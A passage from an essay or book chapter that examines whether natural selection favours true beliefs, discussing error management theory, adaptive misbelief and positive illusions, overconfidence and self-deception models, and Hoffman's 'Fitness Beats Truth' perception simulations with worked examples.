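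The experiments with sounds are in one way better evidence than the studies of courtship. Listeners who only have to judge a distance have nothing to dodge, so their answers are harder to explain as precautions. But a distorted perception is not itself a false belief. A straight stick looks bent when it is half under water, yet people who know about the effect still believe it is straight.

In *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, Fox (2024) accepts that people may inherit distortions in perception, such as the tendency to see a spider as approaching faster than a rubber ball, but argues that they acquire biases in belief and doubt by learning the consequences of mistakes. He proposes that selection gave us the ability to raise or lower the standard of evidence we require, and that we learn where to set it from experience and from what other people tell us.

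Fox's main example is women's doubt about men's intentions. In one study he cites, women past menopause didn't show this bias, and in another, neither did women who were strongly interested in a committed relationship. Fox thinks these women have learned that being abandoned while pregnant is not their greatest worry. An inherited mechanism could produce the same exceptions if it responded to a woman's age and wishes, so the findings don't show where the bias comes from. They do suggest that it depends on a woman's present circumstances, and so is more flexible than a fixed rule to distrust men.

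### Acting on a possibility without believing it

The most serious objection to using the theory against the argument from natural selection is that people can err on the safe side without holding a false belief. McKay and Dennett illustrate this with somebody crossing a road. She looks both ways even when she is almost certain that no car is coming, because looking takes a second and a collision could kill her. She believes only that there *might* be a car, which is true whether or not one appears. If she had to bet her life on whether a car was coming, she would bet that it wasn't. Either mistake would then kill her, so she would have no safe side to err on, and her bet would show what she really believes.

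McKay and Dennett call such a habit an action policy. Someone who follows one guards against the worse mistake when in doubt. The man with the 100 smiles can follow one too. He correctly believes that each woman has a one-in-five chance of being interested, and he approaches all of them because that chance is above his threshold of one in ten. He expected about 80 refusals, so getting 80 doesn't show that he was wrong about anything.

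McKay and Efferson make the same point with an imaginary George Clooney, who minds a slap in the face so little that a 1 per cent chance of success is enough for him to approach a woman. If he knows that 2 per cent of women are receptive to him, he will approach every woman he meets, and 98 per cent of them will slap him. Somebody with perfectly accurate beliefs who wanted to maximise his payoff would do the same, even though the behaviour looks absurdly optimistic.

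An accurate belief can also do better than a flattering one, because it lets the man tell good chances from bad. Suppose that 20 of the 100 women smile broadly, and 16 of these are interested, while the other 80 smile faintly and only 4 are interested. With the same losses per error as before, a man who judges these chances correctly approaches only the women with broad smiles, since the chance that any of the others is interested is below his threshold. He loses 4 units from unwanted approaches and 36 from missed chances, or 40 in all. A man who is convinced that all the women want him approaches everybody and loses 80. Raising his estimates therefore makes a man who already has the right policy worse off, because he allows for the danger of missed chances twice.

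Much of the disagreement comes from the word "belief". Haselton and Nettle say that adopting a belief means behaving or reasoning as if it were true. On that definition, a driver who fastens her seat belt believes that she is about to crash. McKay and Efferson object that this conflates belief with behaviour, and they separate two kinds of bias. A behavioural bias is a tendency to make one kind of error more often than the other. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from the beliefs someone would hold if they perfectly applied Bayes' theorem (the rule in probability theory for revising beliefs in light of evidence) to the same information. The body, for example, has a behavioural bias towards coughing when there is no real threat, because a needless cough does much less harm than disease. This bias does not require the body to have processed any information wrongly.

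McKay and Efferson note that if the theory covers only behavioural biases, it is just expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, applied to fitness. In that case it is almost certainly correct, but it gives no reason to doubt that evolved creatures have accurate beliefs.

Experiments can separate a biased belief from a cautious policy, but not easily. The obvious method is to make both errors equally bad, as in McKay and Dennett's bet. Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett did this with a computer game in which people searched for fruit and guessed each time whether they would find any. Every correct guess earned the same amount, and wrong guesses carried no penalty. The players guessed as though finds came in runs, which looks like a false belief, since the sequence was as random as coin tosses. McKay and Efferson reply that every way of guessing a fair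 coin earns the same on average, so even a player who knew the sequence was random had no reason to avoid guessing in runs.

They suggest telling the players in advance that there will be exactly 50 finds and 50 failures. After two finds in a row, the chance of a third is 48 in 98, so a player who keeps expecting runs will lose money. It would be much harder to argue that such a player was merely playing along.

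### How a false belief could still help

In a commentary published with McKay and Dennett's article, Haselton and Buss agree that selection could have produced men who act as if more women were interested than are, without believing it. But they deny that this shows what selection actually did. The fact that dogs keep cool by panting doesn't show that humans have no sweat glands. They say that whether a particular bias involves a false belief is a question for research on that bias.

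They also describe how a man's false belief that a woman is interested might help him. It could give him a motive to court her and calm the fear of rejection that otherwise stops many men from trying. The belief could even become true, if his confidence or effort attracts a woman who had not been interested before. If he turns out to be wrong, he can drop the belief with little harm to himself.

The point about motive is the weakest, since desire and a one-in-five chance seem motive enough. The point about fear is more promising because it suggests why an accurate belief might fail to produce the best action. A man might be so afraid of rejection that he can approach a woman only if he thinks she is more likely to be interested than not. In the original case of 100 smiles, each with a one-in-five chance of interest, he approaches nobody if his estimates are accurate, and he loses 180 units.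 If he mistakenly puts each chance at three in five, he approaches all of them and loses 80. The false belief reduces his loss by 100 units, but only because it makes up for his fear. With less fear and an accurate belief, he would do just as well here, and better when the chances vary.

McKay and Efferson argue more generally that if a creature could form perfectly calibrated beliefs, with confidence that matched how often it was right, and doing so didn't reduce its fitness in other ways, it could do no better by distorting them. Biased beliefs can therefore be adaptive only if something limits selection's ability to produce calibrated ones. They call this assumption crucial and say that Haselton and Nettle don't mention it.

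Their example is the approaching sound. A listener who could estimate the arrival time without systematic error would do best to do so and then move out of the way in good time. How early to move is a separate question from when the object will arrive. But if the estimates must be biased for some reason, it is better for them to be too early than too late, and selection may favour early estimates.

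It is uncertain what the limit might be. The brain may use the same general machinery for many tasks, so that improving its performance at one makes it worse at others. McKay and Efferson remark that this fits badly with how evolutionary psychologists usually see the mind, as a collection of specialised and largely separate parts. If the part that judges sexual interest is separate, selection should be able to improve it without disturbing the rest. Another possibility, which fits that view better, is that the nerve tissue needed to estimate probabilities accurately takes too many resources to build and run. McKay and Efferson leave it to others to decide between these explanations.

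### The exchange of 2013

Two articles in the August 2013 issue of *Trends in Ecology & Evolution* discussed the question of limits. Johnson and colleagues, including Haselton, gave several reasons why selection might have biased our beliefs instead of giving us accurate beliefs and a cautious way of acting on them. People often can't keep track of how likely various outcomes are and how harmful they would be, and combining this information takes effort and introduces new errors. A biased belief might also require fewer resources to produce, allow a quicker response, or evolve more easily from existing brain machinery. And since selection works through small improvements, it might have reached a biased design and stopped because every path to a better one led through worse designs.

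These are all reasonable possibilities, but most of them apply to action policies as well. "If it might be a snake, jump" is also quick and takes little processing, and an animal can follow it without first believing that it has seen a snake. To show that selection favoured the biased belief, one would need to know whether a real nervous system could acquire that belief more easily than the policy, and Johnson and colleagues don't compare the two for any of their cases.

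*On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, 2013) criticised recent explanations of overconfidence and similar biases for neglecting the difference between cognitive biases and outcome biases. Marshall and colleagues argue that outcome biases are suboptimal but cognitive biases can be optimal. The man who needs to think well of his chances before he can speak to anyone may be an example, because his wrong beliefs lead him to do the right thing. Marshall and colleagues also warn that it is hard to collect evidence about biases in how things seem to the individual. They suggest that developing a proper theory might require studying how the mechanisms that control behaviour evolved and what limits they impose.

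The two groups are closer than their exchange suggests. Both accept that a distorted belief can be part of the best available design under certain constraints. Johnson and colleagues think such constraints are likely and expect biases nearly everywhere, but Marshall and colleagues want the constraints worked out. Until someone does this for men's judgements of women's sexual interest, Marshall and colleagues' more cautious position seems better.

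Johnson and colleagues have some evidence that people fall short of ideal reasoning. They quote the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who concluded that man is "not Bayesian at all". But a defender of the argument from natural selection disputes results like these, so the constraint needs other support, for example from how much energy a brain uses.

### Which version threatens the argument

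As a theory of behaviour, error management does not undermine the argument from natural selection and may even support it. A defender can use it to explain why people who seem to keep repeating a mistake are acting sensibly on accurate beliefs. It also gives psychologists a reason to check how much errors harm their subjects before calling a choice irrational. The defender still has to show that people's beliefs are accurate in such cases, since inaccurate beliefs could produce the same behaviour.

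Only the version about belief threatens the argument, and only if calibrated beliefs were unavailable or too demanding. It then conflicts with the claim that selection favours reliable strategies. A man who firmly believed that all 100 smiling women were interested would be wrong about 80 of them. Selection would still favour him over a man who believed just as firmly that none were interested, because the second man would leave fewer children despite being right about 80 of the women.

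Since accuracy requires resources, a defender can't dismiss the assumption on evolutionary grounds. Like Stich's guess about the rats, this version is enough to rule out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that men's judgements of sexual interest reflect an unreliable strategy that selection favoured. To show that, researchers would have to establish that men overestimate women's real interest as well as their reported interest, that men believe what they say, and that selection favoured the overestimate rather than failing to remove a habit of projecting their own interest onto women.

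Even if a tendency to overestimate women's interest benefits a man overall, the falsehood of any particular belief might not help him. McKay and Dennett compare such cases to smoke alarms. Engineers make them oversensitive because a false alarm is better than an undetected fire, but an alarm that detected every fire and never went off for burnt toast would be better still. Similarly, a man whose bias leads him to approach an interested woman benefits from being right about her, and his mistakes about other women are a drawback of the bias. To contradict the claim that true beliefs are fitter than false ones, a critic needs examples of beliefs that help *because* they are false. Haselton and Buss think a man's unfounded confidence sometimes helps in this way. McKay and Dennett doubt that any of the error management cases meets this standard, and consider people's inflated opinions of themselves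 a better candidate.

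## Flattering beliefs about oneself

Most people consider themselves more honest, friendlier and more intelligent than average. In 2009 McKay and Dennett argued that such opinions are the best candidates for *adaptive misbelief*, a false belief that itself raised the believer's fitness, and did so regularly rather than by luck. They reached this conclusion by going through the kinds of false belief that selection might have favoured and rejecting the others.

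### How McKay and Dennett searched

They begin by asking whether the mind that produced a false belief was working normally. They compare the mind to a computer that solves physics problems with Newton's laws. If a glitch gives the wrong answer about an apple falling from a tree, the computer has malfunctioned. If it gives the wrong answer about an apple travelling near the speed of light, it may be working as its programmer intended. Newton's laws fail at such speeds, but the programmer may have accepted this because a Newtonian program was easier to write.

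Human errors divide in the same way. F.E., a patient with dementia, believed his reflection was a stranger. He had trouble recognising faces, but most people with that problem do not have this delusion. The researchers who studied him therefore proposed that he had also lost some of his ability to reject implausible explanations. Someone who believes a skilled liar, by contrast, may be reasoning normally from false information.

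Most errors of a healthy mind are side effects that selection has tolerated. McKay and Dennett looked for errors that selection had favoured, which had to meet several conditions. The person must really hold the belief, not just follow a policy of acting boldly or cautiously. The belief must be false, or at least exaggerated. It must regularly have helped the believer to reproduce. This excludes the mistake of a man who gets his flight time wrong and misses a plane that crashes, and the false beliefs of soldiers whose general deceives them for his own benefit. The benefit must also come from the belief itself, not just from a useful system that sometimes produces errors.

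McKay and Dennett allow that a false belief may be helpful even if it would help just as much were it true. A father who wrongly thinks his daughter is exceptionally clever may take better care of her, but he would do the same if he were right. The case is still a problem for the argument from natural selection, because an accurate opinion of her would have made him a less devoted father. McKay and Dennett therefore expect selection to have produced tendencies to believe certain things without good evidence, rather than a mechanism for believing falsehoods.

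### Why delusions and religious beliefs fail the test

One proposed example of a beneficial false belief is the delusion of a musician known as B.X., who had been paralysed in a car accident. He became convinced that his former partner was still faithful to him, although she had cut off contact and begun another relationship. According to the case study, the delusion protected him from despair.

McKay and Dennett consider whether the mind might have something like a shear pin, a metal pin in a boat's engine that breaks when the propeller hits a log and so protects more expensive parts. Whatever normally stops people from believing what they want to believe might similarly fail under extreme stress, allowing a comforting false belief. But B.X. had severe head injuries, so brain damage alone may explain his delusion. Some philosophers also doubt that delusions are beliefs, since patients often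 fail to act on them. For example, people who say that an impostor has replaced a relative rarely report the relative missing. And even if a delusion is comforting, that doesn't show that it leads to more surviving children.

Religious belief seemed more promising. Dominic Johnson, Jesse Bering and others proposed that cheating became more dangerous once our ancestors could talk, because witnesses could tell others. They argued that someone who believed a god punished cheats would behave better and so avoid being caught. McKay and Dennett reply that accurately estimating the chance of being caught and acting cautiously would work as well. They add that selection might still have favored belief in gods if such belief already existed as a side effect of how people think about other minds.

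The experiments did not settle whether belief caused the better behaviour. Students cheated less on a computer task when Bering's group casually told them that somebody had seen a ghost in the testing room, but the researchers had not recorded who believed in ghosts. In another experiment, people gave more money to a stranger after unscrambling sentences containing words such as "God". But words such as "civic" and "contract" had a comparable effect, so the religious words may have worked by bringing good behaviour to mind.

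In their reply to commentators, *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, McKay and Dennett are more open than before to the possibility that religious beliefs are adaptive misbeliefs that spread through culture rather than genes. They were impressed by an unpublished finding that religious words make people more aware of how they appear to others, but they still wanted evidence that believers, or groups of believers, do better than others.

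### Positive illusions and health

Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in 1988 that mentally healthy people tend to overrate themselves, their control over events and their prospects. Psychologists call these errors positive illusions.

Kruger, Chan and Roese, in a commentary on McKay and Dennett's article, cite a much-quoted survey of 828,516 American high-school students who took a college entrance test in 1976–77. Seventy per cent of the students rated their leadership ability above average, and 2 per cent rated it below. When asked how well they got along with others, a quarter put themselves in the top 1 per cent.

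People also think highly of those they love. In research that McKay and Dennett cite, 95 per cent of people rated their partner above the average partner for intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and sense of humour. In a study of parents, 86 per cent thought their child had more good qualities than the average child, and 82 per cent thought their child had fewer bad ones. McKay and Dennett suggest that these opinions help couples stay together and look after their children. Parents with more flattering views of their children reported more satisfaction with parenthood. But satisfaction is only loosely connected with how many children survive, and parents may think well of a child because the child has been easy to raise.

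Positive illusions might also improve health directly. Reed and colleagues (1994) collected data in the late 1980s on gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier. Few patients at the time could expect to live long, and two-thirds of the men died before the study ended. The researchers measured "realistic acceptance" of death with a questionnaire. Men scored lower if, for instance, they agreed that they refused to believe the problem had happened. High scorers typically died nine months earlier than low scorers. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for age, time since diagnosis, number of symptoms and self-reported health.

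Taylor's group suggested that positive illusions help by reducing stress. The body's stress response is useful in an emergency but can cause harm if it lasts too long. In a 2003 study of healthy adults, people who thought unusually well of themselves had smaller cardiovascular responses to stress and recovered faster. They also had lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

The AIDS study is suggestive but observational, so some of the men may have accepted death because they could tell they were deteriorating in ways that a symptom count missed. The finding also concerns survival, and a few extra months at the end of a fatal illness need not increase reproductive success.

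McKay and Dennett's own treatment of placebos raises a further difficulty. A patient may recover after taking a sugar pill that she believes is medicine. They follow the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who argued that fighting disease uses so many resources that the body does better to hold some back until help arrives. In the past, signs of help were mostly genuine, so selection favoured responding to them, and a sugar pill triggers the same response. McKay and Dennett therefore classify the patient's false belief as a by-product. They treat the hopeful AIDS patients differently because those men's optimism was unrealistic and seemed to help them directly, but the same is true of the sugar-pill patient's belief. The men's optimism could also be a by-product, if the body's tendency to relax when the future looks good evolved among people whose hopes were usually justified.

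### Doubts about the illusions and their benefits

Wilson and Lynn (2010), in *Adaptive misbeliefs are pervasive, but the case for positive illusions is weak*, object that the research as a whole does not show much benefit from flattering beliefs. They cite a survey of over 15,000 studies, which found that self-esteem was minimally related to success with other people and not consistently related to smoking, drinking or drug abuse. Bullies also tend to have inflated opinions of themselves.

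McKay and Dennett cited a study in which women who coped with breast cancer by denial were more likely to remain free of the disease. Wilson and Lynn find it hard to see how denial could help if it discouraged women from getting treatment. They cite a nine-year study of more than a thousand patients with advanced head and neck cancer, in which hopeful patients lived no longer than those who were losing hope.

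McKay and Dennett answer that "self-esteem" covers several things, and that they never claimed unlimited self-esteem was useful. They had cited an "optimal margin of illusion", beyond which flattering beliefs become harmful. This is a fair reply about self-esteem, but it doesn't address the cancer patients.

Wilson and Lynn think cultures are full of adaptive misbeliefs, because a supposed fact is a good way to motivate people. A group at war, for example, may believe that its enemies lack compassion even for one another. McKay and Dennett reply that one must ask who benefits. A ruler may gain from his subjects' beliefs while the subjects lose, and an idea can spread because its features help it spread, whether or not it helps the people who hold it.

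Kruger, Chan and Roese question whether positive illusions are the norm. People overrate themselves at easy tasks, such as using a computer mouse, but underrate themselves at hard ones, such as telling a good joke. Students think they are more likely than the average student to live past 70, but less likely to live past 100. A simple explanation is that people judge how well they will do and pay too little attention to how well others will. McKay and Dennett respond that selection may have favoured different biases in different areas of life, though they concede that nobody has shown this for these negative illusions.

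Some apparent optimism may come from how psychologists measure it. Researchers often ask people to compare their risk of some misfortune with the average person's, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). If the group's average answer is below zero, they conclude that the group is too optimistic. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that this method can make perfectly accurate people look optimistic.

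Suppose that a disease will strike 5 people in a group of 100, and that everybody knows who they are. The average risk is 5 per cent. The 95 healthy people have no risk, so they correctly say that theirs is below average, and each might answer −1. The other 5 are certain to fall ill and answer +3, the highest number available. The average answer is (−95 + 15)/100 = −0.8, although nobody has made a mistake. In percentage points the differences would cancel out, since 95 people are 5 points below the average and 5 people are 95 points above it. The answers don't cancel out because the scale stops at +3, which is too low to show how far above average the 5 people's risk is.

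The same reasoning predicts that people will seem pessimistic about rare good fortune, since most of them will correctly say that their chances are below average. The students in Kruger and his colleagues' study did think they were less likely than their fellow students to earn over $250,000, which is not what one would expect from wishful thinking. But Harris and Hahn's criticism applies to comparisons of risk, and doesn't explain why people rate themselves as kinder or more honest than average.

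Most people can also be above average in ability. If nine drivers have had no accidents and a tenth has had ten, the mean is one accident each, and nine of the ten drivers are better than average. McKay and Dennett accept this point about driving, but note that people also overrate themselves on traits without such a lopsided distribution.

Later research supports the claim that people commonly overrate themselves. In 2020 Ethan Zell and colleagues combined 291 samples with more than 950,000 people and found that people strongly tend to rate themselves above average, though less so in East Asia. The benefits are less certain. In 2019 Michael Dufner and colleagues combined 299 samples and found that people who overrated themselves were, on the whole, somewhat better adjusted psychologically. They also made a good impression on strangers, but this advantage faded as people got to know them.

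Also in 2019, Alan Rozanski and colleagues pooled 15 studies of 229,391 people and found that optimists had about a 35 per cent lower risk of heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. However, the studies measured whether people expected good things to happen, not whether those expectations were accurate, so a healthy person with good reason to be hopeful would count as an optimist.

### A contest between overconfident rivals

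In 2011 Dominic Johnson and James Fowler proposed a mathematical model in which overconfidence benefits people by helping them win resources from one another, rather than by making them healthier or happier.

Two rivals want the same prize, and each decides whether to claim it. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight and both are harmed, but the stronger one takes the prize. If neither does, neither gets anything. Each rival claims the prize if he thinks he is stronger, but his estimate of the other's strength is unreliable. An overconfident rival also overestimates his own strength.

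Suppose that two stags compete for a prize worth 10 units of fitness, that a fight reduces each one's fitness by 4 units, and that a stag always misjudges his rival's strength by 6 points, too high or too low equally often. A stag of strength 55 meets one that seems to have a strength of 56. If he judges himself accurately, he backs down and gets nothing. If he overrates himself by 2 points, he thinks he has a strength of 57 and claims the prize. What happens next depends on the rival's real strength:

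- If it is 50, the overconfident stag wins. The rival, who judges himself accurately, sees the stag's strength as either 61 or 49, so he fights half the time. The stag gets 10 units when the rival gives way and 6 when he fights, or 8 on average.
- If it is 62, the rival always claims the prize, because the stag seems weaker to him whether he sees a strength of 61 or 49. The overconfident stag loses the fight and 4 units.

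If weaker and stronger rivals are equally common, the overconfident stag gains 2 units on average from meeting a rival who looks like this, while an accurate stag gains nothing. Let *r* be the value of the prize and *c* the cost of a fight. Overconfidence gains *r* − *c*/2 against the weaker rival and loses *c* against the stronger one, so in this simple case it spreads among accurate stags if

*r*/*c* > 3/2.

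The ratio in the example is 2.5. If a fight used up 8 units instead of 4, the ratio would be 1.25. The overconfident stag would then gain 6 units from the weaker rival and lose 8 to the stronger one, so accurate stags would do better.

The benefit depends on the stags' uncertainty about one another's strength. If they could judge it perfectly, overconfidence would only lead a stag into fights with stronger rivals, which he would lose. Overconfidence also stops helping once all the stags overrate themselves by 6 points, because at that level none of them gives way to a weaker rival. Further overconfidence only adds fights against stronger ones.

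But the model does not require a false belief. The same equations describe a stag who overrates himself by 2 points and one who judges himself accurately but claims the prize unless his rival looks at least 2 points stronger, because the two behave identically.

The accurate stag in the example does badly because he follows a poor rule. He claims the prize only if he thinks he is stronger, no matter how valuable it is or how little a fight would hurt him. Suppose he knows that his estimates are always wrong by 6 points. When he sees a strength of 56, he can work out that the rival's real strength is either 50 or 62, and that claiming the prize will gain him 2 units on average. He will therefore claim it without overrating himself. If fights became more dangerous, he could change his behaviour at once, while a stag with a fixed illusion would go on fighting.

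The model therefore explains why selection might favour boldness, but not why it would favour an inflated belief. To explain the belief, one must also assume either a limit on what brains can do, as with men's estimates of women's interest, or some advantage that only a belief can bring.

### Deceiving oneself in order to deceive others

In 1976 the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that deceiving oneself could make it easier to deceive others. A liar who knows the truth may give himself away by looking nervous or hesitating. If people became good at noticing these signs, selection would favour liars who did not know they were lying. Trivers concluded that it was naive to think selection favours ever more accurate images of the world. His proposal makes the false belief itself useful, because a man may be unable to look sincere without believing what he says, whereas a stag can be bold without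 overestimating his strength.

Self-deception has an obvious drawback, because someone who convinces himself that there is no food behind the hill will not go there to eat it. Critics have taken this as a reason to doubt the theory that self-deception evolved to help people deceive others, since people can deceive others without deceiving themselves. The drawback seems smaller for beliefs about one's own merits. A man who overrates his charm may embarrass himself now and then, but he can still find food.

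People can mislead others about their strength while judging it correctly themselves. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (2016) describes a model in which competitors can be overconfident and can also bluff, with a penalty if the bluff is found out. Both traits can evolve together, and a competitor with high real ability may have both. Because the model treats them separately, it does not assume that a good bluffer must believe his own bluff.

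In 2009, McKay and Dennett knew of no direct evidence for Trivers's theory, and a preliminary study by McKay and colleagues found slight evidence against it. Strangers met briefly in groups, and each then played a game with every other member of the group. Both players did well if they cooperated, but each could gain by betraying the other. Afterwards, players could double the stakes in one of their games. They were less likely to choose a game with someone who scored high on a questionnaire about self-deception, which suggests that such people seemed less trustworthy.

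Krebs and Denton, whose view resembles Trivers's, reply that extreme self-deception is probably harmful and that their claim is about the ordinary amount everybody has. The study also tested whether people trusted a partner to cooperate, not whether they believed what he said about his abilities.

*Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), by Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele, describes two experiments with 688 people in all. After a difficult mental task, half the participants learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. When asked privately how well they had done, these people were more overconfident than the rest. The researchers also gave participants feedback that was partly random, so that some became more confident by chance. The extra confidence made them more persuasive.

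This is better evidence than a correlation between self-deception and success, because the researchers changed people's confidence experimentally. People raised their opinion of themselves when they had something to gain, and a higher opinion helped them convince others, which supports both parts of Trivers's idea. But the participants spoke only briefly with strangers. Dufner's finding that the good impression fades suggests that the benefit may be smaller in a group where people have known each other for years, as they had in most ancestral communities.

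### What Dennett concedes and what he keeps

Dennett had once written that our evolutionary history guarantees that treating people as rational is a safe bet. By 2009 he accepted that selection had probably made people wrong about some things because being wrong was useful. He and McKay were tentative about this, and said that nobody could yet tell whether it takes fewer resources for a mind to mislead itself than to inform itself correctly and adjust its policies.

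They still defend the general rule, arguing that "misbelief can only be adaptive against a broad background of true belief". A patient whose unfounded hope keeps him calm must still be right about which pills to take and when. They also argue that minds tend to correct errors that occur regularly. If an alarm clock is designed to run ten minutes fast to get its owner out of bed, she will subtract the ten minutes and sleep on once she works this out. Similarly, people who put on lenses that invert or distort their vision make mistakes at first but get about quite well after a few days.

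A useful false belief can last only if something prevents the believer from noticing and correcting it. McKay and Dennett expect selection to favour flattering errors about desirable traits that are hard to measure, since people are unlikely to be abruptly proved wrong about them. For example, a person may never have to revise an inflated view of his own kindness, though he would discover that he had overestimated his running speed when he had to run.

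If that is right, the true beliefs Dennett has in mind will mostly be ones people can check, such as beliefs about where the river is or whether a branch will hold their weight.

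## Simulated creatures that perceive payoffs instead of facts

The beliefs people can check most easily, such as where the river is, come largely from perception. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues doubt that natural selection made even perception accurate. In 2010 Mark, Marion and Hoffman described simulations in which creatures that perceived the amount of a resource competed with creatures that perceived only its payoff, meaning how much good it would do them. The creatures that perceived payoffs could drive the others to extinction.

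Most vision scientists had assumed that accurate perception makes a creature fitter. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues quote one of them, Stephen Palmer, who wrote that vision "is useful precisely because it is so accurate". The argument from natural selection begins with the same claim about beliefs.

### Two frogs choosing a pool

In these games, two creatures compete for territories that hold different amounts of a resource. One takes the territory that looks best to it, and the other chooses from what is left. Neither perceives the exact amount, because each has only a few *percepts*, or ways that things can look to it. For instance, a creature might see amounts from 0 to 100 as four colours, and how well it chooses depends on which amounts share a colour.

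The payoff is highest at a middle amount. Prakash and colleagues think such payoffs are common in nature, since an animal with too little water dies of thirst and one with too much drowns. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, give the example of a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. Suppose, with invented figures, that pools come in ten levels of saltiness and that a frog sees each pool as either blue or red:

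| Saltiness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for eggs | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| What the salt frog sees | blue | blue | blue | blue | blue | red | red | red | red | red |
| What the payoff frog sees | red | red | red | blue | blue | blue | blue | red | red | red |

Each frog finds two pools, and each pool is equally likely to have any of the ten levels. The salt frog can tell a fresher pool from a saltier one, but blue and red pools both have an average payoff of 6, so it gets 6 on average however it chooses.

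Pools that look blue to the payoff frog are worth 9 on average, and those that look red are worth 4. The frog picks a blue pool if at least one of the two is blue, which has probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Its average payoff is therefore 0.64 × 9 + 0.36 × 4 = 7.2. It does better than the salt frog even though it can't tell an almost fresh pool from a very salty one.

The payoff frog's advantage depends on the payoff rising and then falling as saltiness increases. If the payoff rose steadily, the best two percepts for choosing a pool would be "less salty" and "more salty", and both frogs would perceive the pools the same way.

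The result also depends partly on giving the salt frog a poor pair of percepts. The Psychonomic Society commentary *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* objects that one of Hoffman's games gives the accurate creature useless percepts. The frog example partly supports this objection. If the salt frog saw blue only at levels 1 to 3, it could prefer red pools and get 6.6 on average. But no single dividing line on the salt scale would give it more than that, so the payoff frog would still win.

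Hoffman's group replies in the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception* that their simulations covered every possible definition of accurate perception, and that none could compete with percepts sufficiently tuned to fitness. They also used genetic algorithms, so no programmer had to design the winning creature. Berke and colleagues explain that such a simulation begins with creatures whose percepts are random. The creatures that forage best have the most offspring, which combine their parents' percepts and occasionally mutate. After many generations, creatures with percepts tuned to payoffs dominated the population.

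But the creatures compared must have the same number of percepts. A frog that could distinguish all ten levels of saltiness would always pick the better pool and get 7.6 on average, more than the payoff frog. The payoff frog could match this with a simpler sensory system of five percepts, one for each payoff. Hoffman includes this condition in *The Interface Theory of Perception*, where he says that accurate percepts are never fitter than payoff-tuned ones "of equal complexity".

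In the preprint *When Does Less Information Pay?*, which has not been peer reviewed, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) show why the extra percepts can't hurt unless they use up resources. A creature that keeps all its old distinctions and gains new ones can ignore the new ones. Otherwise, a creature with less information does better only when it can make a distinction that the task requires and the other creature can't make. Suppose a world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a creature has to name the first digit. It succeeds every time if it can tell 00 and 01 from the other two. A creature that recognises 01 and 11 but confuses 00 with 10 has more information on average (1.5 bits instead of 1), but it is right only three times in four.

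They compared every pair of ways to group the four states on seven objectives, making 735 comparisons. The grouping with less information did better in 60 comparisons, and the one with more information did better in 296. The rest were ties or involved groupings with equal information. These counts come from a toy world and don't measure how common either outcome is in nature.

### The "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem

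Prakash and colleagues wanted a result that would hold for more than the payoffs programmed into a simulation. Their theorem compares two creatures that choose in different ways but, unlike the frogs, have the same percepts. Each knows how common every state of the world is, how likely each state is to produce each percept, and what each state is worth. Either creature can use Bayes' theorem to work out how probable every state is, given a percept.

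The creature with the Truth strategy finds the most probable state for each percept on offer and chooses as if those states were certain. The creature with the Fitness-only strategy multiplies the payoff of every possible state by its probability, adds up the results for each percept and chooses the percept with the highest total.

In Prakash and colleagues' example, there are three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3 units of fitness, and two percepts. Given the first percept, the probabilities of the three foods are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. Given the second, they are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The Truth creature therefore takes the first percept for the food worth 4 and the second for the food worth 3, and chooses the first. Its average payoff is

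(1/13) × 20 + (9/13) × 4 + (3/13) × 3 = 5.

The Fitness-only creature chooses the second percept, because it more often comes from the best food:

(1/5) × 20 + (1/5) × 4 + (3/5) × 3 = 6.6.

According to the theorem, if one considers all possible payoffs and all possible frequencies of the states, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, and so eventually drives it to extinction, is at least

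(*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of percepts. This gives 0 for three percepts, 1/2 for five and 0.98 for 101. The result is for infinite populations and sufficiently large finite ones.

Part of the proof is that Fitness-only cannot have a lower expected payoff in a single choice, since it always picks whichever option has the highest. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) objects that this makes the basic result circular, since evolution favours whatever improves fitness. To get the bound, Prakash and colleagues estimate how often the two strategies would rank the same percept highest. They divide the *n* ways of agreeing by the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of percepts, which gives 2/(*n* − 1), and subtract this from 1.

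This estimate treats the two strategies' favourites as unrelated, which is doubtful because both depend on the same probabilities and payoffs. If each percept could come from only one state, the strategies would always agree, however many percepts there were. Prakash and colleagues also let the payoff vary arbitrarily from one state to the next. In nature, a pool that is slightly too salty is usually almost as good as the best one, so a creature that acts on its best guess about the state will often do nearly as well as one that calculates the average payoff. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how often accurate perception would lose in a real environment.

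The theorem also does little to discredit accurate beliefs. The Fitness-only creature gets 6.6 because it has the right probability for each of the three foods. Its beliefs are calibrated, and it acts on them sensibly, like a pedestrian who looks both ways though she thinks the road is probably clear. The Truth creature fails because it ignores its own uncertainty.

Prakash and colleagues would answer that they described both strategies as reasoning about the world only so that the two could compete on equal terms. The abstract of the published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* makes the result conditional on the assumption that perceiving means inferring the state of the objective world, which Prakash and colleagues themselves reject. But then the theorem only shows that a best guess is less useful than an average under one account of perception. It doesn't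 show how a creature that never represented the world would find out which percepts are valuable.

### Icons on a desktop

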